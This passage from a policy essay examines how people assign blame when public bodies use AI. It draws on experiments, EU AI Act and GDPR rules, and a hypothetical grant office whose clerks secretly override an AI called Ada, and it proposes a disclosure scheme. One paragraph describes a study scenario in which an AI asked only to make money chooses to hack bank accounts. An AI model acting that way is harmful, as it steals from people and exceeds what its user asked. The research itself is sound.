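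In the first two samples, with 2,765 people in total, participants blamed the judge about 9 points more on a 100-point scale for following the algorithm's advice than for deciding alone, and about 6 points more for rejecting it. The effects of the various kinds of advice were small, with Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups divided by the spread of their answers) ranging from 0.16 to 0.28. In a third sample of 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but too small to rule out chance. Advice from an algorithm had much the same effect as advice from a probation officer.

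Participants blamed the algorithm when it gave bad advice, but this didn't reduce how much they blamed the judge. In the third sample, participants tended to think that a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on his own judgment, and those who thought so blamed him more. Ozer and colleagues caution that this explanation is less certain than their main result.

Officials may expect AI to shield them from blame even if it doesn't. Ozer and colleagues cite a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50 percent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect to be blamed less for a released defendant's crime if the algorithm had recommended leniency. The head of a grant office could hide her clerks behind Ada for the same reason, and be wrong about what the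 public would think.

Many of these studies only ask people how they feel, but in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants had to pay to punish someone. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some had read advice beforehand, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4. Then 633 Americans, who each had 70 points worth real money, could spend up to 20 of them on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent.

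In an experiment by Leib and colleagues, participants spent an average of 5.41 points to punish someone who had been selfish without any advice, 4.35 if a person had advised the selfish choice, and 4.33 if GPT-4 had. Bad advice therefore reduced the punishment somewhat, by about the same amount whether it came from a person or a machine. When asked to divide responsibility between the selfish decision-maker and the advisor, the same participants assigned about 38 percent to a human advisor and about 36 percent to the AI, a small difference that did not appear in how much they spent on punishment.

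### People who share a task with an AI

A person can attract extra blame by working with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a person who processes bank loans with either an AI or another human. The team makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story leaves it unclear which member caused it.

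People held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale (*d* from 0.24 to 0.71) when the teammate was an AI rather than another person. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to people seeing the AI as less free to act than a human colleague, and so looking to the human for an explanation. The studies were not preregistered and all used bank loans, but the effect appeared in every one.

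This would make it easier for the city to turn a grant clerk into a moral crumple zone, because the public might readily believe that the clerk had made Ada's error.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an AI's share of the blame when the AI cannot legally be at fault. In a preregistered experiment, 199 Americans each acted as a juror in two of four cases in which generative AI had contributed to harm. They divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again.

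About 36 percent of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one case. Three of them initially divided the blame for a leaked manuscript in the same way, but redistributed the 15 percent they had assigned to the AI very differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, first juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
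| Second answer, second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror transferred the AI's whole share to the company. The second increased everyone's share in proportion, while the third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the company took on less than the AI's full share, and the victim, the user or both received more fault. Even when they count proportional spreading as neutral, Nguyen and colleagues find a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers. No comparison group answered twice without hearing about the AI's legal status, so some of this may be ordinary wavering.

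This matters for rulings like the Albanian court's. A court can rule that software bears no responsibility, but people who accept this might not shift the blame to the institution that used it. In the grant office, some of Ada's share could fall on the applicant, perhaps for uploading a blurred payslip. In a lawsuit, the applicant would then receive less money, since courts usually reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault.

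### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Error by an AI, or with its help, against human error | Blame for the authorities | Less with an AI |
| *Hiding Behind Machines* | Failure by an algorithm against one's own failure | Payment to the person who delegated | Higher with an algorithm, but not clearly higher than with a human agent |
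| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Discrimination by an algorithm against discrimination by humans | Responsibility of the public body | No lower with an algorithm |
| Ozer and colleagues | Algorithmic advice against no advice | Blame for a judge | Slightly more in two samples, no clear difference in the third |
| Leib and colleagues | AI advice against human advice | Costly punishment | No difference |
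| Nyilasy and colleagues | AI teammate against human teammate | Responsibility of the human | More with an AI |

The findings conflict partly because they depend on what the AI is compared with. In the punishment experiment, following an AI's selfish advice seems to excuse people compared with having no advice, but no more than having a human advisor does, so one could report the same data as evidence for or against shielding. For the grant office, the relevant comparison is between a letter in Ada's name and the same letter in a clerk's name. The studies by Tao and colleagues and by Alon-Barkat and colleagues come closest to testing this, but their results conflict.

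The experiments took place in different countries and involved different types of harm, and either difference could explain why their results differ. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Dutch participants may therefore have been unusually unwilling to accept an algorithm as an excuse. People may also forgive a miscalculation more easily than discrimination, which suggests that somebody was prejudiced or careless. Separating these explanations would require testing the same story in both countries.

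Blame probably also depends on how independent the AI appears to be. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told about 160 people in Britain and the United States about an AI that steals money by hacking bank accounts. In one version, a user orders the hacking. In another, he only asks the AI to make money, and the AI chooses to hack. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the user's blame at 87 when he gave the order and 50 when the AI chose the method, while the AI's blame rose from 47 to 74.

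Autonomy accounts for only part of that change, because the user who asks only for money has also made an innocent request. Still, the result fits the loan experiments, in which people saw the AI as constrained and blamed the human. It suggests that a public body could reduce the blame it receives by exaggerating its AI's independence. Saying "Ada weighs every application herself" would protect the city better than saying "staff use software to process applications," even though staff make the same number of changes in both cases.

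Carro and Lagnado also found that when the story mentioned the AI's developer, people assigned the developer a large causal role. This reduced the role they assigned to the user, but not the AI's role. A city might therefore deflect some criticism by naming its supplier, which would fit the Dutch finding about outsourcing.

In the studies that are most reassuring about accountability, participants see a judge, a selfish human decision-maker or a loan officer, and they hold that person to account whatever the AI did. An AI front hides the person. People can't think a clerk should have used her own judgment if they don't know she exists, so these results offer little reassurance about the grant office. The Dutch result is more helpful because it concerns a whole organisation, but it doesn't show that anyone would look for the clerk.

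### Who wants an AI to decide

Whether people want an AI to make a decision depends partly on which humans would otherwise make it. In the summer of 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (*Ad Machina*, 2025) surveyed about 2,500 Americans on whether an AI should set the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The researchers could truthfully present the Fed's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, as the choice of either party, because Donald Trump, a Republican, first appointed him and Joe Biden, a Democrat, reappointed him.

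Support for the AI was higher among people who learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. DiGiuseppe and colleagues estimate that coming to see him as aligned with the other party raised support for delegating to an AI by over 45 percent. That figure applies only to people who changed their view of Powell because of the information, so the average effect on everyone who read it would be smaller.

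These people want an AI because they distrust the person in charge. If an official from the other party secretly adjusted the AI's decisions, these people would get what they had hoped to avoid. An AI front may therefore appeal most to the people it deceives most seriously. In the grant office, such people would include a resident who has quarrelled with many of the town hall's staff and is relieved that a machine will read her file.

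Thinking about AI can make people judge humans more harshly. In a preregistered experiment, a team led by Florian Stoeckel asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, people who first considered hiring by AI became more worried about human recruiters, while those who first considered human recruiters became less worried about AI.

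The experiment measured fear of discrimination, so it doesn't show that people wanted an AI to do the hiring. It does suggest that if the city spends a year praising Ada's impartiality, residents may come to think less of human caseworkers, and the city will find it harder to admit that it employs them in the grant office.

Some people would give AI much more authority than a recruiter has. IE University's 2021 *European Tech Insights* survey found that 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI. Most of them had not yet used a chatbot, and approval in a survey does not give an AI the authority to govern.

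Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found that people can trust a government more for using AI and still feel that they are losing control of it. In their preregistered experiment, 1,198 people in Britain read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some descriptions humans did the work, and in others an AI did routine parts of it, with clear benefits. The AI versions raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. They also raised the feeling of lost control by 0.36 points, from 4.14 on a seven-point scale.

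The gain in trust may have little to do with AI, because only the AI versions stressed benefits. A story about faster human caseworkers might have had the same effect. The loss of control is harder to attribute to this difference, since people felt it despite reading about the benefits. When Wuttke and colleagues added a paragraph on a drawback of AI, such as the difficulty of challenging its decisions, trust fell below the level for human administration and the feeling of lost control rose to about 5.4. Between 66 and 71 percent of people who read the added paragraph wanted the state to use less AI.

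One of the two statements used to measure control was "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control." Agreeing with it usually suggests alienation, but for the grant office's applicants the statement would accurately describe the clerks.

### What people tell a machine

People also behave differently when they think no human is listening. In *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), 239 people took part in a health-screening interview with a virtual human, an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed the interviewer was automated, and others that a person was operating it. Those who thought it was automated were less afraid to talk about themselves and made less effort to give a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

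Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) told 98 people that they were chatting online with either a chatbot or a person, though a person wrote the replies in both cases. Participants who talked about their feelings benefited to a similar degree whichever partner they believed they had. Unlike the interview experiment, this study mainly asked how people felt after opening up, so the two results are compatible. People may find it easier to begin talking to a machine and then benefit as much as they would from talking to a person.

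The results of the interview experiment depended on who participants believed was listening. This supports the suspicion that applicants would tell Ada things they would hide from a caseworker. Suppose an applicant writes in Ada's chat window that she has left a violent husband, and the clerk who opens her file plays football with him. Even if the clerk approves her grant and never mentions what he read, she has told a man who knows her husband something she had chosen to tell only a machine.

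This harm is separate from the harm of a bad decision. An applicant can suffer it even when they receive the right amount of money, and even when the clerk changes nothing. The number of people affected depends on how many files the staff open, not on how many results they change. The harm is also difficult to put right, because a tribunal that overturns a refusal can't make the clerk forget what was in the file.

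If being candid helps applicants get money sooner, the city can encourage it honestly by not letting its staff see the part of the file where people describe such things.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measures how people react when they learn afterwards that a human was behind the AI. The mock jurors come closest, but they changed their answers after learning a legal rule about the AI. The participants who unknowingly chatted with a person still believed it was a chatbot when they reported how they felt.

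An experiment on the grant office's secret could have participants apply for a small amount of real money. Everyone in the main comparison would receive the same refusal with the same reasons. The researchers would vary who appears to have made the decision and what participants learn about it the next day.

| Group | Decision-maker named in the letter | News on the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Open clerk | A clerk | An unrelated fact about the office |
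| AI throughout | An AI | An unrelated fact about the office |
| Hidden clerk | An AI | A clerk made the decision, and the office concealed it |
| Hidden AI | A clerk | An AI made the decision, and the office concealed it |

By the end, people in both the "open clerk" and "hidden clerk" groups know that a clerk refused them, so any difference between the groups must come from the concealment and its discovery. Comparing "hidden clerk" with "hidden AI" would show whether people object to this particular deception or to any deception about the decision-maker.

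The researchers should ask participants how much they blame the clerk, the head of the office and the city, and also give them a chance to act. Participants could spend part of their own money to reduce the office's budget, or fill in a tedious appeal form. They could also receive a second letter, this time really from an AI, to test whether they would still defer to one after the discovery. The experiment would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2, which is about the size that Ozer and colleagues found. The deception would need the same safeguards as a Wizard of Oz study.

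If people in the "hidden clerk" group blame the office more than those who knew about the clerk from the start, then discovering the concealment adds to the blame, and a city that hides its staff risks that extra blame if it is caught. But first impressions can last, so people might instead go on blaming the AI after they learn the truth. In that case, an AI front would protect the people behind it even after it was exposed.

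## What the public would need to be told

Nobody knows whether residents would blame a city more after discovering that clerks had been deciding in Ada's name. A law could prevent such a discovery by requiring the city to tell them from the start. The European Union already has several disclosure rules for AI, but most of them protect people who might mistake a machine for a person, whereas applicants to the grant office mistake the clerks' decisions for a machine's.

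### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. In 2026 the EU amended it with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the National Law Review reports took effect on 27 July. The Omnibus postponed many of the rules for "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so Ada would almost certainly count as high-risk.

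| Article | What it requires | Applies from | Would it reveal the clerks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | People must learn that they are interacting with an AI | 2 August 2026 | No |
| 26(11) | An organisation must tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them, or to help make them | 2 December 2027 | No |
| 14 | Humans must be able to oversee a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 | No, although it means that overseers must exist |
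| 86 | An organisation must explain certain decisions to people who ask | 2 August 2026, but perhaps with no effect until December 2027 | Probably, if the applicant asks |

Article 50(1) would cover Ada's chat window. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the notice should help people judge how far to trust what they read. If a service mixes AI replies with human ones, the duty covers the AI replies. An AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it acts, but Ada could satisfy this by naming the city. The guidelines treat employees who follow an organisation's instructions as part of that organisation, so Ada would not have to mention the clerks separately.

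If a clerk types a reply in a chat window below a notice that reads "You are interacting with an AI," the notice is false, but Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to disclose that a human is replying. A lawyer could cite the European Commission's position that notices should avoid any risk of deception. That might persuade a court, but it would stretch a rule about undisclosed machines to cover an undisclosed person.

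The AI Act may not apply if clerks do everything. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A chat window that only passes messages to and from clerks doesn't do that. The most complete kind of AI front, with a person behind every answer, could therefore fall outside the Act.

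Human involvement can even remove a duty to disclose. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, organisations must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as public services, unless a person has properly reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption makes sense if the danger is that nobody checked the text, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know who wrote it.

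Article 14 of the AI Act requires designers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the city will have to give this job in the grant office to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The law will therefore require the city to have people much like its clerks, but paragraph 11 of Article 26 only requires it to tell applicants about Ada, not about those people.

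The city may also have longer to comply than the table suggests. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make even unchanged systems comply by 2 August 2030.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 comes closest to exposing an AI front. A person can ask for a clear explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. If a clerk replaced Ada's result, the city must say so to describe Ada's role truthfully.

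The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. The city might argue that a clerk who rejected Ada's output did not decide on that basis, but it would then have to admit that a clerk made the decision.

But the right covers only people who believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and they have to ask for an explanation. An applicant who thinks a machine treated everyone alike may see no point in asking, and the article doesn't entitle her to know which clerk handled her file. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should let people recognise a violation of their rights. By that standard, the city would have to mention the clerk even if the applicant's letter asked only about the software.

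The date the right takes effect is also uncertain. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. A city could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right before then.

### Data-protection rights that depend on a hidden fact

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, makes the applicant's position more confusing. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A public body generally needs a law that authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, which should include a chance to have a human review the case.

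Suppose the clerks open 1,600 of the 10,000 files.

| What happened to the file | Letters | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opened it | 8,400 | Yes |
| A clerk opened it and kept Ada's result | 100 | Only if the clerk didn't really consider the case |
| A clerk replaced Ada's result | 1,500 | No |

The office sends all 10,000 applicants the same kind of letter, so no applicant can tell which row she is in. If a clerk refused her, she may demand the human review provided for in Article 22, although a human has already decided her case. The office could send her file back to the same clerk, who would refuse her again, and then tell her that a person had now checked Ada's decision.

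The city can also tell residents that a machine decides, so that they believe nobody has favourites, while telling the data-protection authority that staff review the results, so that Article 22 seems not to apply. Green notes that many policies treat a government algorithm as acceptable if a human is involved. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Such rules give an office a reason to exaggerate its staff's role to regulators, even if it hides that role from everyone else.

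The EU Court of Justice made the second story harder to tell in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, borrowers would face a gap in their legal protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency would deny having decided anything.

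Under that ruling, the city can't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve Ada's refusals without thinking. But a clerk who replaces Ada's result clearly isn't drawing strongly on it. A court would therefore want to know how often staff read the files and how often they depart from Ada's results.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claimed that some of this was a trade secret, it had to show the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which would weigh her interests against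 the company's.

For the 8,400 unopened files, the grant office would have to give such an account of Ada's reasoning. That account would be misleading for the 1,500 changed files, but this GDPR right doesn't cover them because it applies only to automated decisions. Before the AI Act was adopted, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, published an opinion piece asking what the Act's right to explanation adds if the GDPR already contains one. One difference is that Article 86 of the Act also covers decisions in which humans take part. An applicant could cite both laws in the same letter and let the city work out which applies, but most people who need help with their heating bill don't have a lawyer to tell them that.

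An applicant's request for her own data might reveal the clerk by accident. In 2023 the Court ruled on a request from a customer of a Finnish bank, Pankki S, who wanted to know which employees had looked at his records. He was entitled to know when someone had consulted them and why. He could learn the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and he and the bank had to take the employees' own rights into account. An applicant to the grant office could use the same right to learn that someone had opened her file two days before Ada's letter arrived.

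All this assumes we can tell when a decision is solely automated. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, doubt that the category is clear, because some human is always responsible for controlling the automation. They also doubt that it picks out the decisions that matter most. A risk score that only helps a judge may deserve more attention than a program that translates company news on its own. It would be simpler for the grant office to tell every applicant what people and software each did than to make applicants' rights depend on whether the decision was solely automated.

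### Nate's investors and federal buyers

Existing commercial law can punish a false claim about AI. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The company promised that users could buy from any online shop with one tap because its AI would fill in the order. Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors also alleged that he hid the true rate from most of his employees. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued him separately.

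These are allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent unless a court convicts him. It isn't clear how far the case had progressed by late 2026.

If the allegations are true, Nate worked much like the most direct kind of AI front. Hiring people to place orders was legal, and the alleged crime was lying about it to get money from investors. Investors cared because software can handle a million more orders at little extra cost, while a call centre has to hire more people. The fraud charges are not about the shoppers, who apparently received what they had ordered.

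A grant applicant is in a weaker position than Nate's investors. The city's claim about Ada is just as false, but the applicant hasn't paid for anything or bought shares, so her loss is hard to describe as fraud. She may have lost the chance to make a better appeal, or told a clerk something she meant only for a machine. Administrative courts in many countries could still overturn a decision that came with false reasons, but she would first have to discover that the reasons were false.

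US federal rules protect a different party, the agency that buys an AI system. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show that they comply by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

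The White House budget office issued the detailed guidance that December, telling agencies to obtain at least the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more, including how the vendor steers the model.

That could expose a vendor's hidden instructions to an agency's staff, which would be useful after the Grok episodes. But the vendor must give the information to the agency, and the guidance doesn't require the agency to pass it on to the public. The guidance also doesn't cover staff who change the results afterwards, or instructions that the agency writes itself, such as the grant office's sentence about households with children.

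Caputo reports that American federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". A memorandum of April 2025 requires agencies to give people affected by high-impact systems a way to appeal to a human. The grant office's applicants need such an appeal, among other things.

### A disclosure scheme for the grant office

Caputo distinguishes two things that outsiders need to understand about a government decision: the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind it, and which official or institution is responsible. The grant office could disclose both without telling applicants how a neural network works.

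It should start before anyone applies. Above the chat window and on the first page of the form, the city could print:

> Ada, an AI system, proposes a result for every application. Caseworkers can read what you write and change the result. Last year they read 1,600 of 10,000 applications and changed 1,500 results. Ruth Keller, the director of grants, is responsible for every decision.

Applicants need to be told about a human clerk before they confide anything, because the clerk can't forget what they have said. Similarly, under the AI Act, people must be told they are dealing with an AI by the time of their first interaction with it.

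The person named should be the director, who can change Ada's instructions, rather than the clerk who happened to open the file. Loi and Spielkamp describe a public employee who misuses a rating tool because her managers gave her little training or time. She has to explain the result, but her managers don't have to answer to anyone. The clerks at the grant office could stay anonymous to the public if the council had openly approved their anonymity.

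The city may worry that residents will trust it less because of the notice. They might, since in one experiment people trusted the government less after reading about a drawback of AI. Some residents prefer Ada because they think no local official will see their file. The notice will disappoint them, but their trust depends on a false belief.

Voluntary disclosure could put the cities that try it at a disadvantage, because an honest city that publishes 1,500 changes will look less reliable than a neighbouring city that claims to have none. A national rule that made every city publish its figures in the same form would remove most of that disadvantage.

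Each letter then needs a mark that shows what happened to the application. A general notice isn't enough. The European Commission takes the same view of AI notices, and gives "Services on this website use AI" as an example of one that is too vague. The office could use three marks:

- **Ada only.** "Ada decided this application. No caseworker read it."
- **Read and kept.** "Ada proposed a refusal. A caseworker read your application and agreed."
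- **Changed.** "Ada proposed a refusal. A caseworker read your application and approved €600, because Ada had misread your payslip."

With the marks, an applicant would know whether to contest a machine's error or a person's judgment, and whether the decision counted as automated under the GDPR. The second mark would mislead her if the clerk had only glanced at the file, so the system should also record how long the clerk had the file open.

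Every letter should offer an appeal to a named person who took no part in the first decision and can see both Ada's proposal and the clerk's reasons. An appeal officer who saw only the final result would be no better able than the applicant to tell how the decision was made.

### The yearly report

Once a year, the office would publish how many results its clerks changed, in which direction and why. With invented figures, the report might look like this:

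| Reason for the change | In the applicant's favour | Against the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Ada misread a document | 380 | 240 |
| New information arrived | 290 | 50 |
| Hardship that the rules didn't foresee | 210 | 0 |
| Suspected forgery | 0 | 180 |
| Not enough money left in the budget | 0 | 150 |
| **Total** | **880** | **620** |

Most of these changes seem easy to defend, and residents may be glad that somebody corrected 620 misread documents. The last reason seems harder to defend, because the clerks cut or cancelled 150 grants when money ran short, regardless of how badly those households needed help. A council member could ask why those households were the ones to lose money, and whether they had simply applied late in the year.

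The count of changes leaves out the standing instructions, so the office should publish those separately. For the sentence about children, it could give the exact wording, who approved it and when, which alternatives they considered, and what difference it makes. The office can easily measure that difference by running last year's applications through Ada again without the sentence and comparing the results. If 240 pensioners would have received grants that went to families instead, residents could debate the sentence knowing the size of its effect.

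This would fit into what Caputo calls a Model and System Dossier, a file that records an AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and successive versions. He also proposes requiring an agency to follow a formal procedure before it changes a model enough to amount to changing the rule the model applies. Replacing "households with children" with "households in work" in Ada's instructions would need a vote, but correcting a spelling mistake wouldn't. The office should publish the instructions automatically from the running system, since xAI's published prompts for Grok once omitted an important line.

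To prevent gaming, the office could withhold the exact suspicion score that leads to an investigation. It can still publish the value choice behind that score, which is to accept four wrongful accusations for each additional fraud caught, because knowing this ratio doesn't help a forger. The city could show the score to a court or the auditor, much as the Court of Justice requires for trade secrets.

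It may be that nobody will read any of this. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people see so many notices that they stop noticing them. That is a good reason to keep the notice to four sentences and put the rest elsewhere. An applicant needs the mark on her own letter, which she will probably read to find out whether she is getting any money. The yearly report is for council members, journalists and advice centres, and one attentive reader among them can raise a problem on behalf of thousands.

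Loi and Spielkamp argue that officials can also answer to the public indirectly, through auditors who have access to information the public doesn't. They compared 16 sets of guidelines on AI in government and found that the debate needed more clarity about what auditors are entitled to see and what an audit is for. Even a good audit can't replace the letters to people affected by a decision, because the auditor may find a mistake only after someone's deadline to appeal has passed.

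### What an override rate can show

An override rate is the share of a system's results that people change. The grant office's rate is 15 percent across all applications, but almost 94 percent among the 1,600 that clerks opened. The city could truthfully publish either figure, but the two give very different impressions of Ada, so it should publish both, along with how the clerks choose which files to open.

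Even then, the rate is ambiguous. Suppose it falls from 15 to 4 percent in a year. Ada may have improved, or the clerks may have become tired or overworked and started accepting whatever she proposes. A high rate could mean that the software is bad or that the staff are interfering with good results.

Two checks would help to separate these explanations. The auditor could test the clerks by slipping 100 old files with known errors into their work. If they correct 85 of them, they are paying attention. Experienced caseworkers could test Ada by deciding a random 400 of the 8,400 unopened files without seeing Ada's results. If their decisions differ from those results in 32 cases, or 8 percent, about 670 of the unopened files probably have a result that a caseworker would have changed. With a sample of that size, the true number could easily be anywhere from 450 to 900. The check would measure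 agreement with caseworkers, who also make mistakes, but it would show the council roughly what it would gain by having staff read more files.

The office should also break the rate down by date and neighbourhood. Its 620 changes against applicants average about 52 a month. If 200 of them fell in December, the council should suspect that the clerks were saving money rather than correcting errors.

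Officials could manipulate the figures too. If the mayor promised to get the override rate below 5 percent, clerks would start leaving mistakes uncorrected. A clerk who wanted a different result could also edit the applicant's details and run Ada again, so that the new result looked like Ada's. The log therefore has to count any result that follows a manual edit as a change, and the council shouldn't set a target for the rate.

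The scheme would take a modest amount of staff time. The computer can print the marks. If a clerk needs three minutes to record her reason for each change, that takes 75 hours a year. Two caseworkers who each spend 20 minutes on 400 sample files need another 267 hours. Appeals would probably take the most time, since more people will appeal once they know that a person can help. An extra 300 appeals at 90 minutes each would take 450 hours. The total is about 790 hours, roughly half of one clerk's working year. Some of those appeals would succeed, and the city would have to pay to correct mistakes whose cost now falls on applicants.

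An office that has already been running an AI front also has to follow up on letters it has already sent. It can search its logs for everyone whose result a clerk secretly changed, then tell them what happened and reopen their right to appeal. For one year of decisions, that means writing 1,500 letters. It should write first to the 620 people who lost money because of the change, especially those who still owe rent.
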